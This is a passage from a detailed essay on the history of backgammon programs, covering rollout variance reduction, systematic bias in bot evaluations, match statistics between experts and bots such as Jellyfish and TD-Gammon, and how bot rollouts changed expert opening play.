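| White fails, Blue wins | 5/24 | 100 | 37.5 | 65 | 162.5 |
| White wins | 15/24 | 0 | 37.5 | 25 | −37.5 |
| **Long-run average** | | **37.5** | **37.5** | **37.5** | **37.5** |
| Standard deviation | | 48.4 | 0 | 16.8 | 96.8 |

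With perfect values, one game gives the exact answer. With the rough values, each game is as informative as about eight ordinary games. With the reversed values, the program needs four games to match one ordinary game, but the average is still right. A user can notice the problem from the large reported standard error.

The proof depends on some conditions:

- The dice must be fair, and each of the 36 combinations must count equally in the average.
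- The program must compare each roll with the average *A*. It must not use its static evaluation of the position before the roll.
- The luck estimates must not affect which moves the bot makes or which games it counts.
- The programmer must have implemented all of this correctly.

Zare's *Hedging Toward Skill* (2000) illustrates why luck must be measured from the average evaluation after the roll. Suppose a bot's static evaluation of a position is +0.2, but half the rolls lead to positions it rates +1 and half to positions it rates −1. If luck is measured from +0.2, it is +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2, so subtracting it would bias the result. Measuring from the true average of 0 removes the bias, because the luck is then +1 or −1.

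Using static evaluations throughout would make the rollout worthless as a test. The estimated luck on each turn would be the change in the evaluation since the previous turn. Over a complete game, these changes add up to the final result minus the starting evaluation, so subtracting them from the final result would give the starting evaluation every time. The reported sampling error would be zero.

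Players reported that the method, when it worked, greatly reduced the number of games needed. Montgomery thought 100 games were typically worth about 2,500 ordinary ones. Woolsey (2001), in *When God is Wrong*, put 72 games with Snowie at about 1,000 to 1,500. Zare estimated that the method reduced the number of games by a factor of 10 or more if the bot evaluated the position well, and perhaps 3 if it did not. If each game is worth 25 ordinary ones, the standard error is five times smaller, so 1,296 games would leave an error of about 0.007 per play instead of 0.036.

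The programs' own figures for these savings were less reliable. In *Questions and Answers about Variance Reduction*, published by GammOnLine, Jake Jacobs and Montgomery discussed how to play an opening 2-1. Jacobs had run 864 games for each play with Jellyfish, which reported them as equivalent to 15,618. The results favored 24/23, which splits the back checkers, over 6/5, which leaves a blot on the 5-point, by 50.1% to 49.5%. A longer rollout of 12,960 games put 6/5 ahead by 50.0% to 49.8%. Montgomery suspected a bug in the "equivalent games" figure and told players to look at the standard error instead. He also had one odd position in which variance reduction had made Jellyfish's results slightly less precise.

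A bot plays better when it looks ahead, but it takes much longer over each move, so before 1996 most rollouts used static evaluations to get through enough games. With variance reduction, a rollout needed fewer games, so players could use lookahead. This also reduced the systematic error, but only because the bot played better. Poor evaluations can greatly bias a rollout's average when the bot uses them to choose moves, but not when it uses them only to estimate luck.

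### What more games cannot correct

Montgomery told Jacobs that rollouts show which decision is best if both players then play exactly as the bot does, not which decision is correct. The best move may be different against another opponent. Against Expert Backgammon, for example, Montgomery thought the correct opening play for a 6-3 was 24/21, 13/7, which is not a standard choice. Even an infinitely long rollout would show only which decision is best given the bot's own play. Montgomery expected rollouts with more lookahead to be closer to perfect play in most cases, but said there were "no guarantees".

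Woolsey had seen how much a rollout's result could depend on the program playing it when he compared Expert Backgammon with a slightly weaker program he had written. He rolled out simple positions such as holding games, in which one side keeps a point in the other's territory and waits for a shot. The programs' results sometimes differed by as much as 0.100. At least one program was badly misplaying one of the sides, but Woolsey could not easily tell where the mistakes were. Either program could have produced a very precise average even if it was making such mistakes.

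*ROLLOUTS OF OPENING MOVES FROM EXPERT BG(2.1)*, a 1994 newsgroup post, summarized rollouts by Expert Backgammon with 27,216 games for each opening move, and noted that the statistical error was very small. By the calculation above, it was about 0.008. This figure doesn't measure how well Expert Backgammon played the games.

A rollout also tends to agree with the bot's original evaluation. Woolsey noticed this when checking Snowie's evaluations of plays from his own matches. Snowie's 3-ply evaluation, which looks two rolls ahead, depends partly on how the bot would play the position afterwards. In the rollout, the bot plays it the same way, whether or not that is correct. If a bot undervalues a slow plan because it follows the plan up badly, it will make the same mistakes in the rollout, and the plan will lose. Agreement between the evaluation and the rollout is therefore weaker evidence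 than it looks. Disagreement is more informative because it occurs despite this tendency. Woolsey collected positions in which the rollout reversed Snowie's evaluation and supported his own play.

Bower pointed out in the discussion Skelton had started that nobody could measure the total systematic error without perfect play for comparison. He guessed that differences of 0.04 or more were meaningful in Jellyfish's best evaluations and rollouts. He also asked Dahl, who estimated that Jellyfish's evaluations with lookahead were within 0.05 of an infinitely long rollout by its static level in most opening and middle-game positions, but could be wrong by 0.2 in deep back games. Rollouts with one roll of lookahead usually differed from static-level rollouts by less than 0.02, but often improved the back-game side's result by 0.05. All of these figures compare Jellyfish with itself, so they leave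 out any mistake it made at every level.

Very long rollouts can make this problem easy to forget. For a position from a match, Bower ran what Snowie reported as more than a million equivalent games for each of five plays. The best play beat the worst by almost five standard errors, but this was a difference of only 29 wins in 10,000 matches. Bower did not believe that Snowie's systematic error was that small, so he treated the five plays as effectively equal.

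### Whether the mistakes cancel

Kansil's defense of weak programs, that they play both sides equally badly, relies on a strong assumption. Suppose the bot's mistakes lose an average of *w* points a game for White and *b* points for Black. The rollout then overstates White's equity by *b* − *w*, so it is right only if *w* and *b* are equal.

A rollout will rank two plays correctly if *b* − *w* is about the same after each, even if it is not zero. Woolsey expected this to hold when the plays were similar. Bower rejected the argument and checked some rollouts from a website that commented on expert matches using 7,776 truncated games played at Jellyfish's static level. He chose four of the positions, ran full rollouts with lookahead, and was "quite surprised by the outcome".

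Bower's objection is mathematically correct, because nothing guarantees that the two sides' mistakes will be equal. He pointed out that in a simple bear-off, a bot might always move a checker from the 5-point to the 4-point when it should move one from the 3-point to the 2-point. These mistakes would cancel only if the opponent reached the same kind of position equally often. But Woolsey's claim was about what usually happens, and later results gave it some support. In his notes on *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, Timothy Chow repeated the book's Jellyfish rollouts with eXtreme Gammon. The equities for many positions differed substantially, but the top-ranked play was often the same. There were exceptions, including a play that Jellyfish ranked first and eXtreme Gammon rated a huge mistake.

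Zare tested the claim about equal mistakes more directly. He chose a position in which Black was trying to contain one White checker, so that Black had difficult decisions and White had almost none. White could hardly make any mistakes with the checkers, and nearly all the errors would count against Black. If the bots' mistakes cancelled, different bots would have given about the same equity. Instead, Black's result tended to rise with the strength of the bot:

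| Bot | Games | Black's cubeless equity |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish, one roll of lookahead | 9,000 | 0.464 |
| Snowie 3, static evaluation | 21,600 | 0.505 |
| Snowie 3, one roll of lookahead, widest search | 1,440 | 0.509 |
| Snowie 3, two rolls of lookahead, four settings | 360 each | 0.525 to 0.542 |

The gap between Jellyfish and Snowie's best settings was 0.06 to 0.08, well beyond the sampling error. Zare could still draw a firm conclusion from such biased rollouts. Since every bot probably underestimated Black, a rollout showing that White should pass a double was good evidence for passing. A rollout showing a take was weaker evidence, because a better player might win more often with Black's position.

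### How much a rollout improves on the bot

A bot can find better moves with a rollout than with its evaluation alone. Suppose its evaluation favors play A, but the bot would win more often by making play B and then continuing as usual. The rollout uses the results of the later moves to correct the first, so it will show that B wins more even though the bot plays no better afterwards.

Galperin built a program on this principle at MIT. He reported in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (1994) that it rolled out every legal play before each move and beat its underlying evaluation function 75% of the time. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996), Tesauro and Galperin used IBM supercomputers to measure the improvement for a range of players. A single decision required the underlying player to make about a million moves.

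The simplest networks in the experiment had no hidden units. One of them lost an average of 0.52 points a game to TD-Gammon without lookahead, but only 0.01 when it chose its moves by rollout. With rollouts, a somewhat better network went from losing 0.32 points a game to winning 0.04. These results came from actual games, 5,000 for each rollout player, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

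Tesauro and Galperin also used about 800 test positions to measure the equity each player lost per move. The full results show an improvement at every level of skill:

| Player | Loss per move without rollouts | Loss per move with rollouts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Same network with random noise added | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
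| Simple network with extra inputs about hitting | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times |
| Network with 10 hidden units, truncated rollouts | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 times |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, truncated rollouts | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times |

Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per move on the same positions, which would make the two truncated-rollout players better than any human. But the answers treated as correct came from rollouts by TD-Gammon without lookahead. If TD-Gammon always misplayed a type of position, its mistakes could have been counted as correct play. Tesauro and Galperin acknowledged that this made TD-Gammon's own score suspect. The smaller network's score is better evidence, but that network used the same input features and also learned by self-play, so it may have shared some of TD-Gammon's weaknesses.

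Rollouts correct random errors most easily. Adding noise to the network raised its loss per move by 0.0265 when it chose moves directly, but by only 0.0051 when it used rollouts. Random mistakes hurt both sides at different times, so much of their effect averages out, but the effect of a consistent misunderstanding does not. If a plan needs three unusual moves in a row and the bot never makes the second, a rollout of the first move cannot show that the plan works. In 1994, Galperin wrote that the evaluation function must not be "coherently flawed" in a way that made it overlook an important strategy. All his results had shown an improvement from rollouts, but he could not prove that they would always help.

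## Matches between experts and bots

A bot's rollouts can all fail to reveal a flaw that affects all of its play, but the flaw should make the bot lose points against a strong human. Players already trusted head-to-head play as a test. Bower (2001), in *Quantifying Backgammon Skill*, noted that until tournaments became popular in the 1960s, playing head to head for money was the only measure of skill. Tournaments never admitted bots, so experts played against bots in specially arranged series.

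The table lists the main matches. The last column gives one standard deviation, which is roughly how far luck alone typically moves the score in a series of that length.

| Program | Year | Opponents | Games | Program's score | Points per game | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | 21 |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 | 1992 | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey, Wilcox Snellings, Joe Sylvester, Joe Russell and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | 18 |
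| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1993 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | 19 |
| Jellyfish 3.0 | 1997 | Nack Ballard | 300 | −58 | −0.19 | 52 |
| Jellyfish 3.0 | 1997 | Mike Senkiewicz | 300 | +58 | +0.19 | 52 |
| TD-Gammon 3.1 | 1998 | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | 30 |

The first three scores seem to show a program catching up with the best players. Tesauro reported that Robertie trailed version 2.1 until the last game of the session, when he went ahead.

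The 1998 series took place at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Davis, who had been the eleventh-highest-rated player in the world in 1991, won by 8 points because TD-Gammon made a bad double in one game and lost a gammon worth 32 points. TD-Gammon was 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. Davis's mistakes in moving the checkers lost him an estimated 0.183 points a game, according to later rollouts, compared with 0.050 for TD-Gammon. That difference amounts to about 13 points over 100 games.

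Tesauro's judgment in *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* that the program had passed the best humans fits those rollouts but not the score, since the program lost. However, a rollout measures a person's moves by a bot's standard, and players wanted matches partly because they weren't sure that standard was right.

### The Jellyfish contest of 1997

Davis also started the longest and most expensive of these tests. In the summer of 1997 he invited Ballard and Senkiewicz, who were among the best players, to Texas to play 300 money games each against Jellyfish. Both put up their own money. *Nack Ballard* (Simborg, 2010) gives the stake as $200 a point. Bower says Harvey Huie backed the bot, while Woolsey says Davis did.

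The organisers tried to make the contest with Jellyfish feel like an ordinary game. The players used a regular board and rolled real dice, so nobody could blame the computer's random numbers. One person typed the rolls and the human moves into the computer and called out Jellyfish's plays, and another sat across the board and moved its checkers. Woolsey, who helped set up the contest and did much of the typing, recalled in GammOnLine that play went at a fairly normal pace.

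Ballard won 58 points and Senkiewicz lost 58, so after 600 games Jellyfish was exactly even. At Simborg's figure, each result was worth $11,600.

Woolsey called this "pretty solid proof" that Jellyfish could play at world-class level. But Dahl, the bot's programmer and a statistician, was quick to point out that winning 58 points in 300 games was not enough to show superiority, according to Bower.

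### How much of a score is luck

The results of money games vary far more than the results of rollouts without the cube, because doubling makes some games worth many times the original stake. In September 1995, Eide (1995), in *1000 Jellyfishgames*, reported what happened when Jellyfish played 1,000 money games against itself:

| Points won by the winner | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
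| Share of games | 35.4% | 40.7% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Two equal players average zero against each other, so the variance of one player's result is the average of the squared scores:

0.354 × 1² + 0.407 × 2² + 0.203 × 4² + 0.006 × 6² + 0.025 × 8² + 0.005 × 16² = 8.33.

The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 2.9 points a game, which Bower rounded to 3. About a third of the variance comes from the 3% of games worth 8 or 16 points, so one bad double could decide a series of 100 games.

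Over *N* games, the standard deviation of the total score is 3 × √*N*. For 300 games that is

3 × √300 = 52 points.

Ballard's win and Senkiewicz's loss were therefore each about 1.1 standard deviations from zero. If two players are equal, one of them will finish at least 58 points ahead in about a quarter of 300-game series. Eide suggested a rule of thumb for deciding when winnings reflect skill. For two players, the threshold is 5 × √*N* points over *N* games, so Ballard would have needed to win 87 points.

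The results also do not show that Ballard was better than Senkiewicz. Their scores differed by 116 points, but the standard deviation of that difference is 73, so the gap could easily have been luck.

Combining the two halves gives a somewhat firmer answer. Over 600 games the standard deviation is 73 points, or 0.12 points a game. At the usual 95% level, the even score is therefore compatible with Jellyfish being between about a quarter of a point a game worse than its opponents and a quarter of a point better. Robertie had estimated that TD-Gammon 1.0, which he thought had a decent chance in regional tournaments, would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game to world-class players. Even after 600 games, then, the score alone is barely enough to distinguish a world-class player from a good regional one.

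Woolsey also played through the games and didn't think Jellyfish had been particularly lucky. At 50 or 60 turns a game, even a 40-game session gives an expert about a thousand of the bot's decisions to examine. That is a much larger sample than 40 results, but its value depends on the expert's ability to recognise a good move. Tesauro noted the same limits in his own tests. Games against people were slow, so usually only a few dozen were possible, and the masters' assessments were partly subjective. Woolsey's assessment and the even score together make a good case for rough parity, but they don't show which side was stronger.

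The early TD-Gammon scores prove even less. Version 1.0's loss of 0.25 points a game has a standard error of 0.42, so its true average could have been anything from a loss of about 1.1 points a game to a win of 0.6. The score is consistent with Robertie's estimate, as Tesauro noted, but also with the program being better than all three opponents. The scores can't establish that version 2.1 was stronger than version 1.0, though nobody who had studied the games doubted it.

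Short matches could mislead badly. Robertie thought Berliner's BKG, which had beaten the world champion 7–1 in 1979, would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players.

People also remembered the results selectively. Simborg wrote in a 2010 profile that Ballard "crushes the strongest computer program in the world" by 60 points in 300 games. He dated the match to 1999 but evidently meant the 1997 one. He didn't mention Senkiewicz, whose loss could equally have been described as the computer crushing a champion.

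### How long a match would have to be

A player's edge is significant at the 95% level when their average win per game is at least about twice its standard error. Showing an edge of *e* points per game takes about (6/*e*)² games, so an edge of 0.1 points takes about 3,600 games. Robertie thought TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans, and showing an edge of 0.03 points takes about 40,000 games.

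Counting match wins doesn't help much. Bower estimated that if one player wins 55% of matches against another, it takes about 400 matches to establish this. The standard error of a winning percentage near 50% is 50/√*N* percentage points, which is 2.5 for 400 matches, so 55% is two standard errors above 50%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the stronger player will win slightly less than 55% about half the time, and the result will then be less than two standard errors above 50%. About 1,600 matches would be needed to make a convincing result nearly certain.

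Computers could play more matches than any human would. In 1996, Jellyfish played three sets of 100 five-point matches against Mloner, a neural-network bot by a German student, Harald Wittmann. Wittmann said in *Computers Battle it Out* (1996) that neither program was strong enough to outplay the other and that a few hundred matches would probably not give a clear result. The 300 matches also didn't test one fixed version of Jellyfish, because Dahl changed its lookahead between sets, and for most of the third set a bug made it double too late.

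After Snowie's release, the American player Larry Strommen proposed a common interface that would let Snowie and Jellyfish play hundreds of matches in about a week without human help. According to Bower, neither Egger nor Dahl showed any interest.

Bots eventually played longer series against each other. Achim (2007), a contributor to the GNU Backgammon mailing list, estimated the uncertainty in some of the results, using a standard error of about 16 wins in 1,000. Jellyfish was clearly weaker than GNU Backgammon and Snowie by then, but Achim was only "a little confident" that GNU Backgammon was better than Snowie. A thousand contests were enough to identify an outdated program but not to rank the two leaders reliably, and they didn't directly compare bots with people.

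### Online ratings

Internet servers seemed to solve the shortage of games. On FIBS, the First Internet Backgammon Server, bots played thousands of matches against people, and the server rated both by the same formula, which accounted for the opponent's strength. In 1996 Jellyfish was rated 1875 and Mloner 1974. Under this formula, a player rated 99 points higher would be expected to win about 56% of five-point matches, close to the edge in Bower's example.

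Bower gave several reasons not to read much into such gaps:

- Even a very experienced player's rating could swing by about 100 points in either direction, mainly because of the dice. Mloner's whole lead over Jellyfish was within that range.
- Some people quit matches they were about to lose, so that the loss never counted. This lowered the rating of whoever they were playing. Montgomery suspected that people did it more often to bots, which don't complain to the administrator. Nobody had proved this, but if it was true, the bots were better than their ratings.
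- The scale drifted over time as weaker players left the server. Jellyfish had stopped playing on FIBS before Snowie started, so their ratings came from different populations.

More matches would reduce the effect of the dice but not the other two problems. Bower concluded only that Jellyfish and Snowie were close to equal. Both were consistently among the top five players on the server, which is good evidence that they were very strong but doesn't settle whether they were stronger than the best humans.

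### From strong play to correct verdicts

If the 1997 contest had gone on for 40,000 games and Jellyfish had come out clearly ahead, players would have known that its moves were better on average. They still wouldn't have known whether it was right about a particular position, which is what they wanted from a judge.

A match score reflects thousands of decisions, so an error in an uncommon kind of position barely affects it. A bot that gave up 0.3 points, a huge mistake, in a type of back game that arises once in 50 games would lose only 0.006 points a game on average. By the formula above, it would take a million games to detect a loss that small, and the score still wouldn't show where the loss came from. A player who consulted the bot about that back game would get bad advice despite the bot's excellent match record.

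The contest also differed from how players used Jellyfish at home. It tested the bot's moves and cube decisions, but not the accuracy of its equities. Jellyfish also played with lookahead, which many rollouts did without, so good results in the contest didn't guarantee good play inside a rollout. Woolsey described a roll of 1-1 that Jellyfish badly misplayed on its static evaluation but got right when it looked two rolls ahead.

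Even a program much weaker than a strong human player could be useful for analysis, as players had found with Expert Backgammon's rollouts.

Experts began to defer to the bots before match results could have justified it. Tesauro wrote in March 1995 that they were willing to trust TD-Gammon's rollouts "virtually all the time", for both moves and doubling decisions. The scores he reported against leading players at that time covered 129 games, in which the program had lost 21 points. The experts' trust must have come mainly from studying its moves and rollouts.

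## How experts changed their play and came to accept the bots' verdicts

Robertie and Woolsey, who wrote the best-known assessments of TD-Gammon, rated it more highly than its match scores indicated. Robertie thought version 2.1 would be the favorite against any human in a long money session, because it never got tired or careless. According to Tesauro, Robertie also believed it had found a few new strategies that improved on top players' usual play. Woolsey concluded from its games that its edge in positional judgment was general.

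Robertie was more reserved about Jellyfish. Early in 1995 he wrote in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* that version 1.0 did far more right than wrong and was the strongest program on sale, but was weaker than TD-Gammon and "not a world-class opponent". Pedersen (1995) asked a newsgroup for opinions that January in *Can JellyFish really play?*, and Woolsey answered that Jellyfish with one roll of lookahead was as good as TD-Gammon. Another player had overheard Robertie arguing the opposite, citing a back game that Jellyfish rated a double and a pass when it was clearly too early to double. Woolsey agreed about that position, but he had compared the two programs on hundreds of others and found TD-Gammon better at back games and Jellyfish better at attacking. He and Robertie therefore differed mainly over how much back games mattered. John Bazigos, who had tested Jellyfish before its release,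 was already giving its long rollouts "oracle status" for most positions.

Bower recalled in 2001 that online players accepted the bots fairly quickly, while many top tournament players held out. His example was Ballard, who was still expressing doubts in 1997, the year he beat Jellyfish by 58 points. By September 2001, Bower wrote, Snowie's evaluations, and especially its rollouts, tended to be "taken as gospel", and many users thought a play was wrong if Snowie marked it wrong. He advised readers to "keep one skeptical eye open". By then Woolsey usually accepted Snowie's verdicts on his own errors, and ran a rollout when he wasn't convinced.

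### The opening 2-1

The best-documented change of mind concerns an opening roll of 2-1. Both main plays use the 2 to move a checker from the 13-point to the 11-point, so the debate is over how to play the 1. A player can "slot" with 6/5, which puts a lone checker on the 5-point, hoping to cover it next turn and own a very valuable point. Or the player can "split" the two back checkers with 24/23, which risks little and gains little.

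The opponent hits the slotted checker with 15 of the 36 dice combinations. A hit sets the player back 20 pips (steps around the board) and leaves a third checker in the opponent's home board, which makes a back game more likely. If the opponent misses, the player can cover the slotted checker with at least 28 of the 36 combinations.

Tesauro wrote in 1995 that experts had slotted almost universally for 30 years, but the consensus was probably more recent. In the newsletter of the Hoosier Backgammon Club (1996), Bower searched his backgammon library and found that writers disagreed in the 1920s, that a book from the late 1960s rated the two plays equally, and that another, by Jacoby and Crawford, rated the slot slightly worse. Opinion moved firmly toward slotting in the 1970s. *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006) connects this with the arrival in the New York clubs of chess players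 who preferred building primes to racing. They called this "pure" play, and its advocates became the stars of the decade. When Robertie surveyed 20 experts for a book in the 1980s, nearly all of them slotted.

Expert Backgammon was the first program whose rollouts contradicted the experts' preference for the slot. They rated the split well ahead, and Bower thought that more than half of players switched to it as a result. Some then went back to slotting, including Robertie, who described his return in an article of the early 1990s. In 1992 *Inside Backgammon* printed Robertie's article on TD-Gammon, with a rollout in which the split again came out ahead. A few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and others copied them. In March 1995 Tesauro called the split the "near-universal" choice and reported that the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

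That same month a reader of Tesauro's article asked a newsgroup whether this was true. Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, replied that the two plays seemed about equal. He accepted many of the bots' other findings on the opening, including one against slotting with 5-2, which "used to be my choice". But he warned that rollouts by a program that played back games badly might underrate slots, since a player whose slot is hit ends up in a back game more often. The rollouts also ignored the doubling cube, and luck could still affect their results.

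Later figures fit Woolsey's warning well. The table gives cubeless equities for the two plays. Bower published the Expert Backgammon and early Jellyfish rollouts in 1996. The TD-Gammon figures come from *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, which Woolsey and Bagai annotated with the program's help. Bower posted the Jellyfish 3.0 results after Webb (1999), in *Opening move rollouts*, asked for hard evidence about opening plays. The last row is from Keith's *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (2006).

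| Program | Slot | Split | Split's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Backgammon 1.61 | −0.081 | −0.001 | 0.080 |
| Expert Backgammon 2.1 | −0.040 | −0.006 | 0.034 |
| TD-Gammon | −0.012 | +0.006 | 0.018 |
| Jellyfish 1.0, static | −0.033 | +0.001 | 0.034 |
| Jellyfish 2.01, one roll of lookahead | −0.009 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Jellyfish 3.0, one roll of lookahead | −0.011 | −0.006 | 0.005 |
| GNU Backgammon, highest level | +0.009 | +0.005 | −0.004 |

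The value of the split barely changed, while the slot's value rose by about 0.09 points between the first program and the last. Bower's standard errors in 1996 were around 0.01 to 0.02 for each figure, so luck can't explain a rise that large, though it could explain any single step after the first. Bower guessed that the newer programs had learned to avoid losing gammons and to win games from a single anchor deep in the opponent's board. Ten years later, Robertie attributed the rise to better back-game play.

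By 2006 both Robertie and Keith recommended the slot, and Keith said most experts now favored it. The slot is also slightly ahead in current rollouts. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 4 away* puts it ahead by 0.009 when the player opening needs four points to win the match and the opponent needs five, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.003 on each play. But when the opponent needs only one point, eXtreme Gammon puts the split ahead by 0.034, even though the slot wins slightly more games. Bower explained a similar case in 1996. The trailing player will double on the next turn anyway, and the leader will pass if behind in the game, so a big improvement helps the trailing player no more than a small one, while a big setback still reduces their chances.

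The split may never have been as universal as Tesauro thought. Keith sampled about 2,500 games for each opening roll, played online between 1994 and 2004, mostly by advanced players and experts. With a 2-1, players split in 60% of the games and slotted in 36%. Some of those slots may date from the end of the period, when opinion was turning back toward slotting, but the survey doesn't suggest that slotting had vanished.

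### What following the wrong advice cost

If the modern rollouts are right, the experts who switched to splitting with a 2-1 in the early 1990s made their opening play slightly worse. A player opens with a 2-1 about once in 30 games, so an error of 0.009 points loses an average of only 0.0003 points a game.

The lesson players drew from it hurt their play more. According to The Gammon Press' *Split or slot in the Opening* (2021), many concluded from three opening rolls that slotting was nearly always a mistake, and began to miss strong slots in other positions. The article's example is a 2-1 rolled a little later in the early game, by a player with a weak, stacked position against a strong home board. Slotting is right by a wide margin there, because splitting raises the chance of losing a gammon from about 20% to 28%. The split would have to win at least 4% more games to compensate, and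 it has no prospect of doing so.

This habit had started early. In their annotated match, Woolsey and Bagai discussed several ways to play a 2-1 from the bar in one position, but neither considered slotting the 5-point. TD-Gammon rated the slot best, 0.017 ahead of Bagai's play. A joking comment printed under the program's name suggested that its earlier lessons in safe play had stopped the humans from thinking of the slot. TD-Gammon had only evaluated particular positions, and people had turned those evaluations into a general rule against slotting.

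Robertie eventually worked out a better rule, that players should take risks when their position is unlikely to improve by itself. After a 4-1 played 13/9, with the new checker on the 9-point, 30 of the 36 rolls make a good blocking point next turn, so the player has little reason to take risks. A checker on the 11-point after a 2-1 adds far fewer good rolls, so the slot is worth the risk. In 1995, Woolsey had suggested the same reason for the 4-1 result. Robertie turned it into a general rule by asking why the later bots treated such similar rolls differently.

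### Sylvester's 4-4

Players could try the split for themselves because opening rolls come up in every game, but they couldn't do that with a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and played 8/4*(2), 11/7(2), which hit a checker, made the 4-point and added a block on the 7-point. The match commentators, Goulding, Robertie and Ballard, all approved. Tesauro found it hard to imagine a good human player making any other move.

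TD-Gammon also chose 8/4*(2), but used the other two fours to move its back checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. This looked wrong because experts considered the 21-point a better defensive anchor than the 17-point, and the 7-point a better block than the 11-point, where the other two checkers would stay. But in a long rollout by TD-Gammon, its own play came out nearly a tenth of a point better. Tesauro wrote that most experts were willing to accept the result, because they now regarded a TD-Gammon rollout as the most reliable way to analyze a move. Some also decided that they had underrated the 17-point in general.

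A gap that large was unlikely to be luck, but TD-Gammon had both proposed the play and run the rollout that supported it, and the rollout would have repeated any mistakes the program made after Sylvester's move. The experts were relying on TD-Gammon's general competence in this kind of middle game, and Woolsey's analysis of its other games gave them some reason to. The broader claim about the 17-point was easier to check, because players could test it in other positions and with other programs.

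### Rechecking the books

Woolsey and the former world champion Hal Heinrich collected such surprises in their 1996 book, *New Ideas in Backgammon*. According to KatGammon's account of the book, Dahl gave them a version of Jellyfish that could roll out whole matches and flag any play it rated significantly worse than its own choice. If Woolsey and Heinrich had also missed the recommended play, they kept the position for study. They then gave several hundred of these positions to a panel of experts and ended up with 104 problems. McCollough adds that the panel had eight members, and that most of them had to get a problem wrong for it to be included.

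So by Jellyfish's standard, a top player had gone wrong in a real match in all 104 positions, and most of the panel would have gone wrong too. The number doesn't show how often experts erred, because Woolsey and Heinrich looked only for failures. A search for positions where a bot disagrees with nearly every expert will also collect the bot's worst misconceptions along with the experts'. Woolsey and Heinrich ran an elaborate series of further analyses to guard against this, but those analyses also relied on Jellyfish.

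Jeremy Bagai, Woolsey's opponent in the annotated match, did the same for five classic books, by Jacoby and Crawford, Dwek, Magriel, Cooke and Robertie. He checked them with Snowie 3 and published 120 problems whose original solutions were wrong. Storer's (2001) review of Bagai's book, *Classic Backgammon Revisited*, reports that more than 40 of these problems came from *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (1978) by Barclay Cooke, who had been one of the strongest critics of the split. It also reports that over half of all the solutions in Cooke's book were wrong, and many looked ridiculous by the standards of 2001.

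Storer admitted that Cooke's reasoning was logical and often hard to fault, but Cooke's premises were wrong. Readers had trusted his faulty analyses because he also got many positions right. A 1989 French textbook reproduced one of them almost unchanged. Before the bots, an author could repeat a respected predecessor's mistake for years, and nobody could prove it was a mistake.

Bagai's rollouts gave him the right plays but no explanations, so he supplied his own. Storer thought one explanation was mistaken. In the position concerned, Magriel had recommended 7/4, 7/6, but the rollouts ranked 8/5, 8/7 higher. Bagai's reason was that the 7-point would be useful later as part of a prime. Storer suspected that the next roll mattered more, because the choice of point affects which numbers each side can use immediately. To test this, he created two altered positions by moving one of White's blocking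 points one space in either direction, leaving Black's structure unchanged. In both, Jellyfish's rollouts put Magriel's play ahead of 8/5, 8/7, by 0.019 and 0.081. These results support Storer, because Bagai's argument about the prime applied equally to the altered positions. Storer praised Bagai for not being a "bot-kisser", someone who blindly accepts Snowie's verdicts. His own test used a bot to check a player's reasons as well as the moves.

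### Why players came round

Winning persuaded many people, but it was weak evidence for any one opening play. A player opens with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 in about one game in ten. Even if splitting had been 0.08 points better each time, as the first Expert Backgammon rollout suggested for 2-1, it would have added only 0.008 points a game, and detecting an edge that small would take more than 500,000 money games. The "notable tournament successes" that Tesauro mentions couldn't have shown that the split was right. Wins were also weak evidence for slotting, which players took up in the 1970s because the people who did it were winning. Those people may have been better at the rest of the game.

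The rollouts were better evidence. By 1995, Expert Backgammon, TD-Gammon and Jellyfish had all put the split ahead for at least some of the opening rolls. Expert Backgammon used hand-written rules and the other two were neural networks, so their agreement was some evidence that the split was better. But Woolsey had found that all three had trouble with back games, and programs that share a weakness can reach the same wrong answer.

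Commercial release mattered more for ordinary players than for the top experts. Robertie and Woolsey had formed their opinions of TD-Gammon while few others could use it. IBM released it to the public only in 1995, in a version that could play but not analyze. Jellyfish, which cost $220 with its rollout program, let anyone with a suitable PC test a published answer at home. Bazigos predicted that magazine writers would struggle to find problems that their readers couldn't solve with software. In GammOnLine, Woolsey recalled that the average tournament player improved greatly after Jellyfish went on sale, and that the typical good player's style moved towards racing and attacking. This also put pressure on experts who still had doubts, because their opponents were now studying with the bots. Woolsey had already concluded from TD-Gammon's second version that the top players would have to learn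 from it to keep up.

With Jellyfish, players had to pick which positions to check, and they naturally picked ones that had seemed difficult. Snowie, a later program, could import a whole match and mark every error. Woolsey found that his computer took 10 to 20 minutes to analyze a seven-point match. Players now learned about mistakes in moves they had never doubted, and they saw a number beside each mistake.

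Even Woolsey didn't fully understand that number. In one position, Snowie scored a safe play as an error of 0.151, which Woolsey called a "monstrous blunder". When he gave the same player ownership of the cube, the error fell to 0.075, although the estimated wins and gammons were the same. He worked out that Snowie doubled the figures when it predicted that the opponent would double next turn. A user who didn't know this could easily conclude that the idea behind the play was much worse than it was.

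### Whether the bots preferred what they played well

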